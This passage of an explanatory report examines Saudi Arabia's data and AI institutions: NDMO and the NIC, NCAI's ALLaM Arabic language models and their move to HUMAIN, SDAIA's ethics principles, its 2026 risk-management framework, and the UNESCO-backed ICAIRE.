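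NDMO's decisions also affect how much business the NIC gets. Under the 2019 draft, data that an agency classified as Secret had to go to the NIC, and NDMO now defines what counts as Secret. If the six platforms in the National Data Index are the same six as the National Data Bank's, as the matching number suggests, agencies improve their scores by using the NIC's products. NDMO's head, Alrebdi, has also announced the NIC's results, saying in September 2026 that the data lake had passed 500 systems, according to Akhbaar24's *دمج 500 نظام حكومي في بحيرة البيانات الوطنية*.

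Two authorities outside SDAIA can judge whether the NIC's systems are secure and well run. The National Cybersecurity Authority sets the security rules, and the Digital Government Authority oversees digital services and government cloud operations, as DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) explains. NDMO and the committees that punish violations of the Personal Data Protection Law consider whether an agency should have received someone's data. Those committees also belong to SDAIA, according to the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad's *"سدايا" تفرض غرامات على مخالفات حماية البيانات الشخصية* (2026), which reported a round of their decisions in June 2026. SDAIA could therefore be the operator, regulator and tribunal for a complaint about Nafath.

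The objection is strongest for personal data, where outside checks are weakest. There is no public evidence that the NDMO has treated the NIC leniently, but individual agencies' scores are not public either. Publishing the NIC's compliance score and the evidence behind it would be a simple way to answer the objection without separating the two bodies.

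## The National Center for Artificial Intelligence, and who writes the rules for AI

The closest thing to a public remit for NCAI is one sentence in SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020), which makes the center responsible for driving the execution of the AI strategy, coordinating research, developing AI solutions and building expertise. The sentence describes the center's role but doesn't grant it legal powers. SDAIA's professional standards framework reserves original jurisdiction over research and innovation for SDAIA itself, so NCAI presumably does research on SDAIA's behalf.

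Yaser Al-Onaizan, who became NCAI's chief executive in November 2023, described its mandate in more practical terms in an interview, LEAP Forward's *The Best Is Yet To Come*, as "to prioritize use cases, develop national solutions, and upskill talent". His main medical example was a system that examines images of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. NCAI developed it with the King Khaled Eye Specialist Hospital, and it was in clinical trials at 13 clinics. He said about 800,000 people in the kingdom develop the condition.

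Al-Onaizan also complained that bureaucracy made it hard to get data for AI. He was talking about the whole country, but NDMO and the NIC regulate and store much of the government's data, and putting them under the same authority as NCAI had evidently not solved the problem.

### The 2030 targets

The strategy set national targets for 2030 but did not divide them among the three bodies. The targets are therefore only an indirect measure of NCAI, which is responsible for driving execution on AI.

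| Target for 2030 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|
| About 15,000 local specialists and 5,000 experts in the workforce | More than 11,000 specialists trained |
| Basic data and AI skills for about 40% of the workforce | More than one million people trained |
| Top 20 countries for peer-reviewed publications on data and AI | No current rank confirmed |
| About 30 billion riyals of foreign investment and 45 billion of local investment | No running total confirmed |
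| Top 10 in the open data index | First or 41st in 2024, depending on the index |
| About 300 startups | No current count confirmed |

The strategy contains no target for the kingdom's overall rank in AI.

The number of specialists is an undated figure from Indiplomacy. It looks close to the target, but the target is for people working in the field, while the figure covers people trained, some of whom may have taken other jobs or left the country. The literacy target is much further off. The Saudi Ministry of Education's *A National Celebration* reports that the Samai training program has reached over one million citizens. One million would be 40% of a workforce of 2.5 million, but the Saudi workforce is several times larger, and some of those trained may be students.

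There is no reliable way to tell whether Saudi Arabia is on course to meet its targets for publications and investment, the two closest to NCAI's research role.

### How NCAI adapted a model to Arabic

NCAI's best-documented work is ALLaM, a family of language models for Arabic and English. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) lists the whole team under one affiliation, the National Center for AI at SDAIA. The team built three of its four models on Llama 2, which the American company Meta had trained mostly on English and whose weights anyone could download. It trained the fourth, a small model, from scratch.

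The first obstacle was Llama 2's vocabulary. A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and Llama 2 often split Arabic words into single letters. *Kitab* ("book"), for example, has four letters in Arabic, so splitting it this way would take four tokens instead of one. At that rate, a text would take four times as much processing, and only a quarter as much would fit into the model's memory at once. The team trained a separate tokenizer on Arabic text and added its tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary.

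Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The new tokens had no trained embeddings, so the team started each one with the average of the embeddings of the pieces into which Llama 2 would have split the word. The new token for *kitab* ("book") would start as the average of the embeddings of its four letters. This average only roughly approximates the word's meaning, but the model learned much faster from it than from random numbers.

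The team then continued the training on a mixture of English and Arabic. The two smaller Llama-based models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, saw 1.2 trillion tokens, and the largest, with 70 billion, saw half as many. The full mixture had three parts:

- **English**, 660 billion tokens, so that the model would not forget what it already knew. Code made up 39% of this part.
- **Natural Arabic**, 270 billion tokens from websites, books, news, Wikipedia and transcripts of audio.
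- **Translated Arabic**, 270 billion tokens that the center's own translation system produced from English sources.

Half of the Arabic text had therefore been translated from English. The translations made training more stable and helped the model keep its English, but they are an odd fit with the project's stated goal of supporting the cultural values of the Arabic-speaking world. The later stages addressed that goal more directly. The team fine-tuned the models on millions of sample instructions and answers, and then on 25,854 human-verified comparisons of a good answer with a worse one, covering subjects such as religion and Middle Eastern culture.

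The scores below, in percent, are for the versions that follow instructions. Jais is an earlier Arabic model.

| Test | ALLaM 70B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B | Jais 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, written in Arabic | 75.9 | 40.8 | 36.3 | 62.4 |
| General knowledge, translated into Arabic | 62.2 | 32.9 | 60.1 | 30.2 |
| Saudi education exams | 78.4 | 30.6 | 71.4 | 38.5 |
| Arabic mathematics | 56.8 | 25.5 | 59.7 | 32.5 |
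| General knowledge in English | 75.4 | 61.2 | 78.4 | 57.6 |

ALLaM was far better than the model it started from, even in English. The Saudi exam results are the most convincing, because the training team had no access to the questions.

ALLaM compares less favorably with Llama 3, which Meta released while ALLaM was in development. On the first test, Llama 3 70B scored 36.3, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 54.0. A large model should not do so much worse than a small one from the same family, so something probably went wrong in that evaluation. On the other four tests, ALLaM and Llama 3 are fairly close, and each scores higher on two. Llama 3, a general-purpose model without NCAI's Arabic training, had nearly caught up with ALLaM, at least on these tests.

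These results are all out of date now. In a separate test of Arabic conversation, the 70B model narrowly beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old in 2024.

### HUMAIN takes over the model and its team

ALLaM, NCAI's model, first appeared as a pilot chat app in May 2023. A year later SDAIA released it on watsonx, IBM's platform for businesses. IBM (2024) reports that the announcement came during a conversation between its chief executive and Esam Al-Wagait, the director of the NIC, which operates data centers. Al-Onaizan also took part in the conference, but Al-Wagait shared the main stage for the launch.

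In 2025 the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN, a company that builds data centers, AI models and applications. According to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite*, HUMAIN absorbed SDAIA's model development team and took over developing and commercializing ALLaM. Al-Onaizan also moved to the company. DeepFest, an AI conference, lists him as HUMAIN's deputy chief executive and president of its "Intelligence" unit.

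In August 2025 the company launched HUMAIN Chat, an app based on a new model called ALLaM 34B. HUMAIN (2025) describes the model as building on NCAI's earlier models, while Middle East AI News reports that HUMAIN trained it from scratch. Both can be true if the company used NCAI's methods, data and staff but not the earlier models' weights.

It is unclear how many people moved. LEAP's *Yaser Al-Onaizan* credits him with leading more than 600 scientists and engineers on the Arabic model at NCAI, while HUMAIN counted just over 120 AI specialists behind ALLaM and the app. The two figures may not count the same kinds of staff, but they are consistent with a sizable group having stayed behind.

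There is little outside evidence on the new model. Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, put 23 prompts to HUMAIN Chat five times each and had three other AI models grade the answers. He concluded that the model was robust and culturally grounded, but 23 prompts are very few for a test that covers five dialects as well as arithmetic, creative writing and safety.

HUMAIN has since turned to a Chinese company, MiniMax, for its most ambitious Arabic model. On 3 September 2026 it announced humain-m3, which has 428 billion parameters and is based on a MiniMax model, Xinhua reported. According to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026), HUMAIN commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it. NCAI had also started from a foreign model, but its own staff adapted it, whereas HUMAIN bought a finished one. ALLaM's place in HUMAIN's plans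 is now uncertain.

### What NCAI does in 2026

NCAI still exists. Its deputy chief executive, Hotham Altwaijry, opened the last day of DeepFest in September 2026 with a speech on partnership between people and AI, including AI's uses in software development and at work generally, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deputy CEO of NCAI Highlights AI's Future at DeepFest 2026* (2026). The article mentions no new model, paper or research project from the center. Altwaijry's LEAP profile emphasizes strategy and ensuring that data and AI initiatives have a measurable national impact.

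NCAI's current research role is therefore undocumented. It may still run the medical projects that Al-Onaizan described, or do research through universities. Saudi Gazette's *SDAIA, KAUST sign MoU to develop AI research and innovation in Saudi* (2021) reports that NCAI signed an agreement that year with King Abdullah University of Science and Technology to launch a joint AI research center. But NCAI has since lost its best-known product, its chief executive and at least part of the team that built the model. It seems most plausible that NCAI now promotes and coordinates the use of AI more than it builds AI.

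### The AI ethics principles

Saudi Arabia has no AI law and has announced no plan to pass one, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. It relies on guidance, and SDAIA publishes a lot of it, including separate guidelines on generative AI for the public and for government, guidelines on deepfakes, and a framework for adopting AI.

The ethics principles are the foundation for much of this. They apply to public, private and non-profit organizations throughout the life of an AI system, and come with controls and checklists. Gowling WLG, a law firm, lists seven:

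- **Integrity and fairness:** reduce bias from data or algorithms.
- **Privacy and security:** protect personal data and block unauthorized access.
- **Humanity:** respect human rights and cultural values, avoid deception and leave people in control of their choices.
- **Social and environmental benefit:** contribute to sustainability without causing harm.
- **Reliability and safety:** make sure the system works as expected.
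- **Transparency and explainability:** make it possible to understand how the system reaches decisions.
- **Accountability and responsibility:** assign clear roles and keep humans in oversight.

Most of these principles could just as easily be another country's, and CMS notes that they closely mirror those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The risk framework that SDAIA published in 2026 bases its version on Islamic values such as justice, human dignity and doing no harm.

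### The 2026 risk framework

The National AI Risk Management Framework offers a method for deciding whether an organization such as a hospital may use a particular AI system, a question that principles like these leave open. Gowling WLG dates the framework's publication to April 2026, but Arab News covered it as new in late September (Elshaeri, 2026, *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*). SDAIA may have published the text first and promoted it later.

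The method has five phases. Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples wants a language model to summarize patients' files for its doctors. The hospital first describes the system's inputs, outputs and users, and where a human checks the result. Next it lists the risks under seven headings, ranging from bias and privacy to misinformation and overreliance on the system. For example, the system could leak many files or produce clumsy sentences.

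In the third phase the hospital rates each risk from 1 to 4 for likelihood and from 1 to 4 for impact, and multiplies the two:

| Chance per year | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare: below 1% (1) | 1, Low | 2, Low | 3, Medium | 4, Medium |
| Unlikely: 1–10% (2) | 2, Low | 4, Medium | 6, Medium | 8, High |
| Likely: 10–50% (3) | 3, Medium | 6, Medium | 9, High | 12, High |
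| Near-certain: 50% or more (4) | 4, Medium | 8, High | 12, High | 16, Catastrophic |

A large leak of sensitive data counts as a catastrophic impact. If the hospital puts the chance at 5% a year, the risk scores 2 × 4 = 8, which is High.

In the fourth phase, treatment, the hospital can avoid the risk by changing or dropping the system, reduce it with safeguards, transfer part of it through a contract or insurance, or accept it. If encryption and tighter access cut the chance of a leak to 0.5%, the score falls to 4, or Medium, and management decides whether to launch. In the last phase, the hospital monitors the system and repeats the assessment when the data, the model or the use changes.

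The scale gives everyone common terms for describing risk, but multiplying likelihood by impact hides differences between risks. Clumsy sentences are near-certain but do little harm, so they score 4, the same as the remaining risk of a catastrophic leak. A hospital that ranked its risks by score alone would give the two equal priority. A 40% annual chance of a catastrophe is rated only High, because the top level requires the maximum score for both likelihood and impact. Organizations would do better to look at the impact column separately before they accept any Medium risk.

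The same bunching appears in SDAIA's own worked example, in which a government agency uses a language model to draft internal reports, with human review and no sensitive data. SDAIA identifies eight risks and rates them all Medium.

### Whether the rules bind, and who wrote them

The framework covers every government and private organization in the kingdom, but CMS describes SDAIA's AI guidance as non-binding unless it is linked to an enforceable law, such as the PDPL. The hospital could probably ignore the scoring table without penalty, but it must comply with the PDPL when it gives the model its patients' files. Gowling WLG still expects the framework to influence future enforcement and liability, and a company could make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

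It is harder to establish which part of SDAIA wrote either document. Gowling WLG, CMS and Elshaeri credit SDAIA as a whole. Gowling WLG adds that SDAIA issued the risk framework under Cabinet Resolution 292, the usual basis for NDMO's AI remit. That would make NDMO the likely author of both.

The other evidence suggests that NDMO did not draft the AI documents. NDMO's own list of its tasks does not include AI, and CMS says that SDAIA issues the AI guidelines while NDMO sets and enforces policies on government data. Another unit of SDAIA therefore most likely drafted the AI documents. SDAIA's name on the cover is weak evidence for this, because SDAIA also adopted the rules on secondary use of data, under which NDMO handles disagreements. There is no direct evidence that NCAI wrote either document.

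NDMO still affects government AI through its data classification rules. SDAIA's generative AI guideline for government requires agencies to comply with data classification, bans the use of restricted data and calls for human review of all outputs. An agency must therefore consult NDMO's rules before giving a document to a chatbot.

### The International Center for AI Research and Ethics

A fourth institution, the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) in Riyadh, now works on both AI research and AI policy. It operates under the auspices of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The Cabinet approved its creation in July 2023, and UNESCO made it a "Category 2" center that November, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute*. Such centers carry UNESCO's endorsement but are not legally part of it. In 2026 the Cabinet approved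 ICAIRE's statute, which sets its legal, financial and administrative arrangements.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* lists four areas of work for ICAIRE: AI research and development, awareness of AI ethics, skills and policy recommendations, and international cooperation. Its research and development work overlaps directly with NCAI's task of coordinating AI research, and its work on skills and policy recommendations overlaps directly with NCAI's task of building expertise. SDAIA's president has also promised to support ICAIRE's research, according to Okaz, so the two centers may compete for SDAIA's money and attention.

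In practice the overlap is probably smaller. ICAIRE's best-known programs are a scheme for women in AI, an international AI Olympiad and a multilingual dictionary of data and AI terms. None of these resembles building a language model or testing an eye-screening system. ICAIRE also works for UNESCO's member states, while NCAI's job is to serve the kingdom. The two are most likely to duplicate each other's work in research on AI ethics and policy, where ICAIRE has an explicit mandate and NCAI has only a general one.
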